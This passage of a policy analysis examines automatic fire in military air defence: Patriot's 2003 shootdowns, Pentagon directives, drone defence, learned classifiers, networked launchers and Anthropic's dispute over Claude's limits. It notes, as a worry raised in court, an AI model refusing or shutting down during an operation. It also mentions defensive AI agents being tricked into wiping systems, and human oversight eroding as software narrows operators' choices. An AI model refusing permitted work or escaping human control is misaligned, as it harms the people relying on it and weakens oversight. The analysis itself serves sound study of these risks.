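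The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is odder. As Scharre notes, the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, and the exemption isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon defending such a vessel could therefore fire automatically at a slow aircraft that an operator had several minutes to examine, and still be exempt. Rules of engagement might forbid the shot, but the weapons policy would not require senior officials to consider the risk first. The case for automatic fire is weaker here than on a destroyer, because there is no crew on board to be killed if the weapon fires too late.

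The 2023 text drops the clause on lost communications, but this probably matters less than it appears to. The text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode, and a weapon that switched to choosing its own targets whenever it lost contact would have one. Still, the old version prohibited this behaviour outright in weapons that skipped the review, whereas the new one lets officials review and approve it.

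Other additions address problems like those of 2003, whether or not the drafters had Patriot in mind. Controls should now indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, so an officer who orders launchers to "ready" should know whether that will fire a missile. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It does not specify what level is acceptable, or whether to measure it per friendly flight or per engagement.

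### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts. No updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

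A yearly review could help if it draws on accidents and test results. It could also weaken the safeguards, because each revision gives officials who want faster fielding another chance to argue for looser terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would suit air defence, where the gun or launcher often does none of these things.

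A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary that a revision that weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He asked how the new text would prevent such incidents, including those resulting from an AI system's targeting recommendations. He also suggested that an adversary might deliberately provoke an accident so that a host country would restrict American access to its bases.

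Congress has moved towards firmer rules. The defence act for 2026 has a provision on notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the following year's act that would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and return to manual control. The directive already requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to be designed so that somebody can supervise its engagements.

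The same draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful part for air defence. With such a record in 2003, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned of the false tracks reported in Jordan. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

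### Taking away Patriot's authority

Weapons policy takes years to change, but commanders in a war can withdraw permission to fire within hours. In 2003 they restricted Patriot in steps, first keeping launchers in standby after the loss of the Tornado. When that safeguard failed and White died, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This was drastic, because unit commanders normally keep the right to defend themselves whatever else their superiors forbid.

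The restriction may not have reached every battery at once. Riggs's sources said that Echo Battery, which was out of contact with headquarters, still had authority to fire the day after White's death. An order withdrawing authority had to go through the same communications as any other order, and these were among the weakest parts of the air-defence network.

Withdrawing permission for automatic fire seems to have done little or no harm to missile defence during the war. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that the Defense Science Board counted as threats to its assigned areas. The restriction also came almost two weeks into the invasion, when fewer missiles remained that it could affect.

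In a heavier attack, the consequences could have been much worse. In the earlier example, a crew facing a Scud 60 km away had about 20 seconds to decide. If the crew needs eight seconds to report the track and a distant controller needs another eight to check it and answer, only about four seconds are left. A battery that could reach headquarters only through a neighbour's radio would probably get no answer in time. Early warning from other sensors would give the crew more time, but several missiles arriving together would quickly use it up.

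Nobody seems to have published when batteries regained their authority, or whether they regained all of it. Hawley lists the removal of that authority among the reforms that followed the shootdowns, which suggests that some limits remained after the invasion.

Moving the decision to a higher headquarters makes it safer only if people there have better information. An Air Force controller may know that a friendly jet is due back, or have a radar picture from another type of sensor. The admiral who agreed to the *Vincennes*'s engagement in 1988 had no such information, so his consent added no protection.

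### Withdrawing authority and removing the capability

The Air Force's order left automatic mode in Patriot's software, which could still run a whole engagement and still mistake an aircraft for a missile. The restriction was therefore easy to reverse, which is valuable when a large raid might arrive at any time. But because it existed only in orders, it would last only as long as commanders kept it in force. The Army had advised against automatic mode early on, yet its 1987 manual described it as the preferred mode.

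The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, even though it passed its tests. Engineers developed this small loitering weapon after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Leaders decided against it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search covered more ground or lasted longer.

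The risk of a false match grows with the area searched. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each square mile contains two lorries of roughly the right size, and that the weapon mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. A full search of 62 square miles then produces 62 × 2 × 0.001, or about 0.12 false matches, which is one for every eight weapons if none finds a real launcher first. Doubling the area doubles the risk, even with the same recognition software. A longer search also adds to the risk, because more vehicles drive into the area.

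LOCAAS's search area, about 160 square kilometres, is less than twice the area of the circle within which a naval Phalanx's bullets can fall, so size alone can't explain why the Navy accepted Phalanx and the Pentagon rejected LOCAAS. Phalanx responds to objects flying at the ship, and sailors nearby can order it to hold fire. LOCAAS searched for targets on ground where civilians might be present, and nobody could call it back. Work writes that a data link could have solved the control problem, but would have raised the price and introduced new vulnerabilities.

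Work presents LOCAAS as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon if it considers the weapon too risky. One cancelled programme is modest evidence for that, especially since the price of a fix also counted against LOCAAS. But the Navy fielded an anti-ship Tomahawk missile in the early 1980s that searched for its target in a similar way. That missile had a narrower task, looking for a ship near a position where someone had already located one. The Navy never used it in combat and later retired it.

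### Air defence in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019, as Work notes, they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, but they had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The definition is especially important for air defence, because a ban that used the Pentagon's definition would cover Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes.

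Some proposals avoid this result by defining the weapons narrowly. In 2018 China suggested that the weapons of concern are those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Neither Patriot nor a Phalanx with an operator at its controls would fit that description. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross instead proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area and duration, and requirements for their supervision. Air defences that met these conditions would remain legal without being exempted by name.

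Many governments prefer a general standard. The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join them, and NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A Phalanx firing automatically at a supersonic missile would meet the standard of meaningful control if the crew only has to decide when and where to switch the gun on, but not if a person has to examine each target, as Bode and Watts would like.

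In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to work out elements of an international instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. In November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting rules. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures.

The Red Cross suggests, among other limits, restricting autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. This limit could make the drafting difficult. A warship in open water can often meet the condition, but a C-RAM gun beside a city or a Patriot battery under an airline route usually can't, although people on the ground there may need the protection most.

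## Automatic fire in drone defence, vehicle protection and networked missile defence

Beyond ships and missile batteries, standing engagement authority has spread furthest on armoured vehicles. A tank's active protection system uses small radars and launchers to destroy anti-tank weapons in flight, much as Phalanx destroys missiles close to a ship. Counter-drone weapons and networked missile defences could use the same authority, but there is much better public information about what they can do than about who may let them fire.

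### Active protection for vehicles

Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* traces active protection to Russian systems of the late 1970s and 1980s and credits Israeli work in the 2000s with making it prominent. Two Israeli systems, Rafael's Trophy and Elbit's Iron Fist, are particularly popular.

Trophy's radar detects and tracks small, fast objects. If an object is going to hit the vehicle, the computer sets off a countermeasure that throws metal slugs at it. Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY* (2023), a datasheet from the American supplier, lists the threats covered as anti-tank missiles, rocket-propelled grenades, recoilless weapons and shaped-charge shells from tanks.

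A crew could not approve most of these shots. At 250 m/s, a rocket-propelled grenade covers 100 m in 0.4 seconds, and a person needs about 0.2 seconds just to press a button in response to a flash they expect. The system has to detect and react within milliseconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*. An anti-tank missile that flies 2 km at 200 m/s takes ten seconds, which might give the crew time for a hurried approval if the radar detected the launch. But the crew can't know which weapon will come next, and a setting that waits for approval would leave the tank unprotected against grenades.

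The machine's decision is also simpler than Patriot's. It has to determine whether an object will hit the vehicle, but not who fired it, because a rocket fired by a friendly soldier by mistake is just as dangerous as an enemy's. There are no pilots to protect, and the people most at risk are soldiers and civilians near the vehicle, whom the slugs or debris could hit.

The crew therefore controls the system almost entirely through settings chosen beforehand. Leonardo DRS advertises user-defined protection zones and states that Trophy fires only at threats that endanger the vehicle. A commander with infantry walking on one side could presumably limit fire in that direction, but this would leave that side exposed. Nobody can veto an individual shot at close range, so a person "on the loop" can switch the system off after a mistake but can't prevent the first one.

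Armies have fielded active protection systems, but not on every vehicle they wanted to protect. *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), records that by 2018 the US Army had chosen Trophy for trials on the Abrams tank, Iron Fist for the Bradley and Iron Curtain for the Stryker, a lighter wheeled vehicle. A year later, DOT&E reported that the Army had tested two more systems on the Stryker but had selected neither these nor Iron Curtain, because of their performance and immaturity. Even a successful interception leaves fragments that can damage the vehicle, and the Abrams relies on its heavy armour to absorb them.

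Trophy also reports to the crew what kind of weapon was fired at them and where it came from. A person still decides whether to fire back, though the report may be mistaken. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised local defence would cover the automatic shot at the rocket, but not an automatic shot at the people who launched it.

### Drones and the return of saturation

Most drones fly more slowly than missiles, so a defender has longer to decide about each one. But they are cheap enough for an attacker to send many at once. Suppose 20 drones approach together at 50 m/s and a radar detects them 5 km away, 100 seconds before they arrive. A laser with a range of 2 km can fire at them for the last 40 seconds and needs five seconds to destroy each one. An operator takes 15 seconds per decision, as in the earlier examples, and starts as soon as the radar detects the drones.

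| Form of control | Drones destroyed by one laser | Drones destroyed by four lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | 6 | 6 |
| One approval for the whole group | 8 | 20 |
| Automatic fire | 8 | 20 |

In an invented example with one laser, automatic fire stops only two more drones than approval of each shot, because the laser is slow. With four lasers, a single operator can't approve each shot fast enough, and 14 drones get through. Approving all the drones as one group works as well as automatic fire and still counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The example favours group approval because every drone arrives in one formation and the lasers never miss. If drones keep appearing from new directions, the operator has to keep making new decisions, and the case for standing authority to fire gets stronger.

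Group approval also assumes that the group contains only enemy drones. Small drones often carry no IFF equipment, and both sides in a war may fly the same commercial model. Better image recognition can tell a drone from a bird, but it can't show which side launched a drone that both sides use. To identify enemy drones, the defender needs to know where friendly drones are flying or forbid friendly flights where the weapon may fire.

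The US Army has fielded some of the weapons for this job and is developing others. In *US Army's air defense modernization boss on missiles, machine learning* (Judson, 2024), Colonel William Parker, who led the Army's modernisation team for air and missile defence, described equipping a third battalion with M-SHORAD, a short-range air-defence system for protecting troops on the move. The Army has also mounted a 50-kilowatt laser on a Stryker. *The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Army wants a wider range of interceptors for its existing launchers. These programmes don't show whether a soldier must approve each shot, and C-RAM is still the Army's clearest example of automatic fire.

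Some of the faster, more automated drone defence is still only planned. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced Swarm Forge, a project to find "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Breaking Defense (2026) suggested that this might include software that coordinates a defence against missiles and drone swarms faster than people could. This is informed speculation, because the Pentagon memo gave no examples.

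According to CSIS, Ukraine and Russia have gone further and already field software that selects targets and directs force. CSIS's description doesn't establish how much authority the software has, because a program can select a target and then wait for a person to approve the attack.

### From written criteria to learned classifiers

Patriot and Aegis classify tracks largely by criteria that people wrote, such as speed, altitude and course. Camera-based drone defences often use learned classifiers instead. Engineers train a classifier on many examples with labels such as "drone" and "bird". The computer predicts a label for each example, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts the numbers in its formula, called weights, to reduce later errors.

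A toy classifier with two inputs shows how this works. The input *x* measures the regular flicker from spinning propellers, and *y* measures the steadiness of the flight, both from 0 to 1. Suppose training produces the score *z* = 6*x* + 3*y* − 5. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this score into an estimated probability that the object is a drone.

| Object | Flicker | Steadiness | *z* | Estimated probability of a drone |
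|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Bird | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.9 | 5% |
| Drone gliding with its motor off | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 15% |

If the weapon fires at anything above 90%, it attacks the ordinary drone, spares the bird and misses the glider, perhaps because the training examples contained no gliders. If the threshold were lowered to 10%, the weapon would attack the glider but also more birds. The cause of the mistake is easy to see here because this classifier has only three weights. A classifier that works on images may have millions, none of which corresponds to an idea like "propeller".

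Engineers can examine a learned classifier's training examples, measure its error rate for each type of object, and test which parts of an image change its score. But they can't read it as a set of conditions, as an Aegis captain can read a doctrine statement. After the loss of the Tornado, the RAF board could identify specific criteria that needed tightening. A similar board investigating a learned classifier might find that descending jets often scored as missiles, but find no rule to correct.

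Written criteria are only better if somebody examines them, however. Patriot's clock error went unnoticed in ordinary, readable code.

Jules Hurst, in an essay in a Modern War Institute collection on autonomy, argues that a learned classifier is reliable only where conditions match its training. An image classifier needs thousands of hand-labelled training images, taken from the same angles and at the same resolution as the images it will process in use. Hurst cites a Google algorithm that recognised vehicles on a road but made startling errors when they were upside down. His conclusion that algorithms "cannot dependably generalize" is too strong today, since models trained on larger and more varied data cope with many unfamiliar scenes. But he is still right that even extensive testing can't predict a classifier's error rate in every circumstance.

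Rare mistakes are hard to rule out by testing alone. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that Patriot met the earlier limit of one mistake per 450,000 flights, testers would need about 1.35 million flights without an error. Simulations can supply that many flights, but they include only the situations that someone thought of.

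The same limit applies to written criteria, but engineers can also reason about how those criteria will treat untested cases. A rule against firing at anything above 300 m protects every airliner at cruising altitude, as long as the altitude reading is right. Engineers cannot show in the same way that a learned classifier will never mistake an airliner for a missile. Tests also go out of date when engineers retrain a classifier on a new enemy drone, because the new weights can change how it classifies objects it used to recognise.

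Every unit with the same software has the same flaws. Suppose each of 60 batteries has a 1% chance of failing to recognise a new type of drone. If the failures were independent, a battery that missed the drone would almost certainly have neighbours that recognised it. If all 60 run the same classifier, the average number of failures is still 0.6, but there is a 1% chance that every battery misses the drone, leaving the whole force defenceless against it. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools one battery can reuse it against the others. Older software had shared flaws too, such as the clock error, but flaws in learned classifiers are harder to find by reading the code and harder to correct without changing anything else.

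Hurst would let such an algorithm run unsupervised only if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or control measures can keep the risk low. A shot at a small drone over an empty field might meet the first condition. Near an airport, a commander would need to control the risk, for example with a written rule that blocks fire above a certain height or beyond a certain distance, whatever the classifier's score. The system would then act on the classifier's learned judgement only within limits that people can still read.

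### When the network chooses the weapon

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and launchers that used to work mainly within their own batteries, so one unit's radar can supply the track for another unit's interceptor. According to Judson, by early 2024 the Army had approved full-rate production and planned to equip the first unit in fiscal 2025, but was still correcting problems from the system's first operational test. Parker called the work "complex" because the Army was introducing IBCS, a new radar and a new launcher system for shorter-range threats at about the same time, and a delay in one could hold up the rest.

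Connecting launchers makes it necessary to decide which of them should fire at which target. Textbooks treat this as minimising expected damage. For each target, the computer multiplies the damage that target would do by the chance that every interceptor sent against it fails, then adds the results across all targets.

Suppose a drone will arrive shortly before a ballistic missile. The defending battery has one long-range interceptor, with a 90% chance of stopping either of them, and a cheap interceptor, which has a 70% chance of stopping the drone but can't reach the missile. A drone hit does 1 unit of damage and a missile hit does 10. If the battery fires the long-range interceptor at the drone because it arrives first, the expected damage is 0.1 from the drone and 10 from the missile, or 10.1 in total. If it uses the cheap interceptor on the drone and keeps the long-range one for the missile,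 the expected damage falls to 0.3 + 1, or 1.3.

One good reason to automate the choice of weapon is that no operator can compare all the possible plans. With ten interceptors and five targets, each interceptor can go to any target or stay in its launcher, which gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, plans. But an operator can still consider whether a particular target might be a friendly aircraft, and a person could still approve the target while the computer chooses the launcher. People also have to decide how much each defended site is worth. If planners count a city as ten times more valuable than an air base, the software will apply that judgement in every raid until somebody changes it.

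A network could prevent mistakes like shooting down the Tornado, and its software could reject an object that appeared on only one of two types of radar. But if the software accepts a false track, the network can send that track to every launcher at once. Data links can also fail, as they did before the *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets.

Stopping a shot would also depend on the network, because a soldier beside a launcher may not see the track that the launcher is about to engage. Full-rate production of IBCS shows that the Army wants the network, but it does not show that the Army has allowed the software to launch interceptors without approval.

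Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States, would add weapons in space. The short time available to hit a missile while its engines are burning could create strong pressure for automatic fire. Suppose a long-range missile's engines burn for about 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to establish a track, and an interceptor in orbit needs 100 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves about 35 seconds to decide whether to fire. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile at this stage, so the decision would depend heavily on knowing about planned launches.

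There is little public evidence about who would have the authority to launch. Breaking Defense (2026) mentions that Golden Dome has its own portfolio manager, a post for managing a set of military programmes. The post is evidence of how the Pentagon intends to build the system, but not of whether a person would approve a launch.

### General-purpose models in command software

General-purpose AI models have entered military work mainly through software for analysts and planners. A model can have three quite different roles. It can give advice, for instance by summarising intelligence reports. It can help plan an attack by proposing targets and the units to strike them. Or it could have authority to fire, so that its output would launch a weapon without a person's approval.

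Most documented uses are for advice or planning. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map and control platform from the software company Palantir. A memo from the deputy defense secretary made Maven a "program of record", which provides stable funding, as part of an effort to connect sensors and weapons more closely. Such a connection can carry recommendations quickly, but the memo's funding decision does not let Maven fire weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using such tools during the fighting and said that humans made the final decisions.

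The Pentagon has used Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, since 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an April 2026 order from the D.C. Circuit. That phrase is vague, but *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives more detail about what Anthropic's terms allowed, including the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. These permissions don't show what Claude did in any particular operation.

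Planned uses go further than documented ones. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to build semi-autonomous software agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is roughly an engagement sequence, and "execution" could mean anything from passing coordinates to a gun crew to launching a weapon. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon's AI work had concentrated on streamlining staff tasks such as sharing targeting data.

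Officers can also be rushed when they approve targets during planning. If a planning tool proposed 50 targets in an hour and one officer had to review them all, the officer would have 72 seconds for each, not much longer than the crew that shot down the Tornado had. But officers usually have more time to plan a strike than to answer a missile, and a commander can avoid the problem by insisting that they use it.

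### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

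Anthropic's objection was limited to the current technology. In a public statement, the company accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable for them, but that officials had not taken up the offer.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms within three days. According to the California court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk.

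The declaration relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

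Much of the disagreement was about what control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. The California court found that Anthropic had no back door into the Pentagon's systems, could not see how the military was using Claude and could not technically enforce its bans, which existed only in the contract. The appeals majority's argument did not depend on a back door. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Both points can be true, because a supplier may be unable to interfere with the copy a unit is using today yet still influence how the next version behaves.

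The majority also held that the law did not require a bad motive. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate and deceptive interference, not a company's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that other suppliers would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

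The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but it doesn't give any AI model authority to fire. Neither would a contract for "all lawful uses", because a new autonomous weapon would still need the Pentagon's own approvals. Such a contract does remove a limit that an outside company could assert in court. That limit was weaker than it appeared in the public argument, because Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to report its own compliance.

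The two sides also feared different failures. The government feared a model that would refuse to act when soldiers needed it, with results like those at Dhahran, where Patriot never fired. Anthropic feared one that would act on a mistake, as the Patriot battery did when it shot down Lieutenant White. Removing restrictions on use addresses the government's worry but does not make the model's judgements more accurate.

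### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command is meant to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It will also promote robotic and autonomous equipment across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

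The Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operating. Its target start date is 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to consult Congress before then, because a new command of this type needs legislation. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons.

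Under these plans, the command would have "service-like authorities", and the memo adds that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Authorities here are mainly powers to buy equipment and organise forces, such as the Army and Navy already have, not standing authority to engage targets. Vincent reports no decision to let the command's drones choose and attack targets without approval.

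The names can also cause confusion. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a separate regional organisation in April, five months before Hegseth's speech. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put one manager in charge of both its counter-drone task force and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That manager oversees missions, programmes and funding, but the reorganisation does not change who may order a counter-drone weapon to fire.

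## What the record predicts about giving AI wider authority to use force

The Pentagon has not yet announced how much authority its new drones will have to fire. Past decisions about automatic air defence support five predictions about how militaries will settle such questions. The evidence comes from a few weapons, most of them American, and a small number of accidents, and most of the predictions have exceptions.

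### Authority follows time pressure more than proven reliability

The best evidence comes from the Patriot missile system. The US Army came to prefer Patriot's automatic mode because it expected fast, intense attacks, and it kept using that mode despite warnings from its own studies and tests that the mode's logic was unreliable.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the same risk in computer networks. Organisations may let AI agents make tactical decisions because the agents are fast or too numerous for people to manage individually. Neither reason means the agents decide well, so mistakes may increase. A defensive agent might disconnect systems or wipe computers by mistake or because an attacker tricked it.

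The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also puts speed first. According to CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, the strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It is unclear from that sentence alone whether "alignment" refers to the aims of AI systems or to agreement among offices.

There is evidence against the prediction too. The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS, the loitering weapon, because of the risk of unintended attacks, and Aegis captains have gone months without activating their automatic rules. In an essay in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski found no evidence that any country had used an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop. Countries have good reason to hide such use, but some evidence would probably have come out if it were widespread.

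Adoption is also slow for reasons unrelated to reliability. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and oversight. Testing can selectively hold back unreliable weapons, but bureaucracy delays reliable ones too. According to Rodriguez's summary of an October 2025 interview, Scharre expects the pursuit of speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but over decades.

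Time pressure seems to matter most when waiting would get the defenders killed. On a ship, the radar horizon and the missile's speed set the deadline. When a staff plans an attack, the deadline often comes from wanting to act before the enemy does, and each side can shorten the other's deadline by moving faster. That kind of pressure has no obvious limit, so it could justify automation in many more situations than air defence did.

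### Militaries accept automatic fire most readily for defending a small area against objects

The US Navy fielded automatic weapons for sinking crewed vessels at about the same time as its automatic defensive guns. The CAPTOR mine entered service a year before the first production Phalanx guns, and the anti-ship Tomahawk missile followed soon after.

Defensive automatic weapons have spread much further than offensive ones. By 2018 at least 30 countries were using supervised automatic weapons to protect ships, vehicles or bases. Israel had sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars without approval, to only a handful of foreign buyers. Heller (2023) writes that it is unclear whether two newer attack drones used in Ukraine, the Lancet and the Punisher, have ever operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises them.

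The Pentagon's weapons policy reinforces the pattern by exempting supervised local defence from senior review. If the pattern holds, militaries will let AI fire at drones near a base well before they let it search for and attack vehicles across a province.

### Authority widens by degrees

Patriot's targets came to include ballistic missiles, Phalanx moved from ships to crowded bases, and the Pentagon expanded its exemption to cover networked weapons and uncrewed vessels. Bode and Watts attribute the operator's shrinking role to many such steps.

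A decision to give AI wider authority to use force gets harder to reverse with time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that weapons programmes gain supporters once procurement begins, and that forces come to depend on the equipment they field.

However, an upgrade can widen the range of targets a weapon can attack without widening its authority to fire on its own. When Phalanx gained the ability to shoot at boats and helicopters, the Navy kept a person in the loop for those targets. Militaries gave weapons wider authority mainly where there was little time to respond.

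Software makes it easier to expand a weapon's role in small steps, and harder to notice the expansion. The 2023 directive requires a new review when a change to an autonomous weapon is substantial. Ten updates that each enlarge its search area by 10% might each seem too small to require a review, but together they would make the area 2.6 times as large. Moving a system to a new place can also take it outside the conditions it was built for. ARI reports that the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven software was trained mainly on images from Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until developers added images from there.

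### Human control survives on paper after it weakens in practice

The Pentagon's 2023 directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Scharre considered important. But the phrase can apply both to an Aegis captain who spends months testing a rule and to a Patriot crew that accepts whatever the screen shows.

AI that only gives advice can produce the same gap. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, describes operators who formally make the decision while software ranks and narrows the information they base it on. Human authority then matters more at the design and authorisation stages than at the moment of attack. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control.

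The accepted wording on human control hasn't weakened consistently. The Cove notes that the United Kingdom's 2024 rules require "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control". People have also kept real control in some cases. Alpha Battery examined a false missile track in 2003 and held its fire, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had full control when he shot down an airliner.

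Exercises that include false tracks can test whether a crew's approval adds any judgement. Suppose a crew approves fire at 98% of the real missiles and 95% of the false ones. Its approval raises the odds that a target is real by a factor of only 98/95, or about 1.03, so the crew adds little judgement even though it is "in the loop". If a crew instead approves fire at 90% of the real missiles and 10% of the false ones, its approval raises the odds ninefold.

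ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people or crewed targets. The rule would allow waivers and exempt time-critical defence. The exemption is unavoidable, because a subsonic missile crosses the Phalanx's effective range in five seconds. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, like the one that killed Lieutenant White. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, by the RAF's account. The rule might prevent some hasty attacks elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't have prevented either of the 2003 shootdowns.

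### Accidents narrow authority for a time but rarely end it

Phalanx stayed in service after its three accidents, and so did Aegis after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Patriot batteries lost the authority to fire on their own, but automatic mode stayed in the software.

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that the military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, and he calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. That seems too strong, given how little visible harm the restriction did to missile defence in that war. He also describes humans as "in the loop" in both shootdowns, which fits the Tornado, but nobody approved the shot at White's aircraft.

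Militaries may have kept these weapons after accidents because they were hard to replace. No sailor with a manual gun could reliably stop a missile in its last few seconds of flight. A military could more easily take authority away from an AI that plans attacks, since human staff can do that work, though more slowly. But it would have to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

### Which predictions carry over to an AI command agent

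A command agent is software that receives a goal, makes a plan and gives tasks to sensors and weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent could take an order like "maintain air superiority over sector 7", break it into smaller goals, and reorder them when a new track appears. It could send a drone for a closer look without human approval, and raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern in its memory had preceded an ambush.

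It is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's command platform, uses such an agent at its core. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

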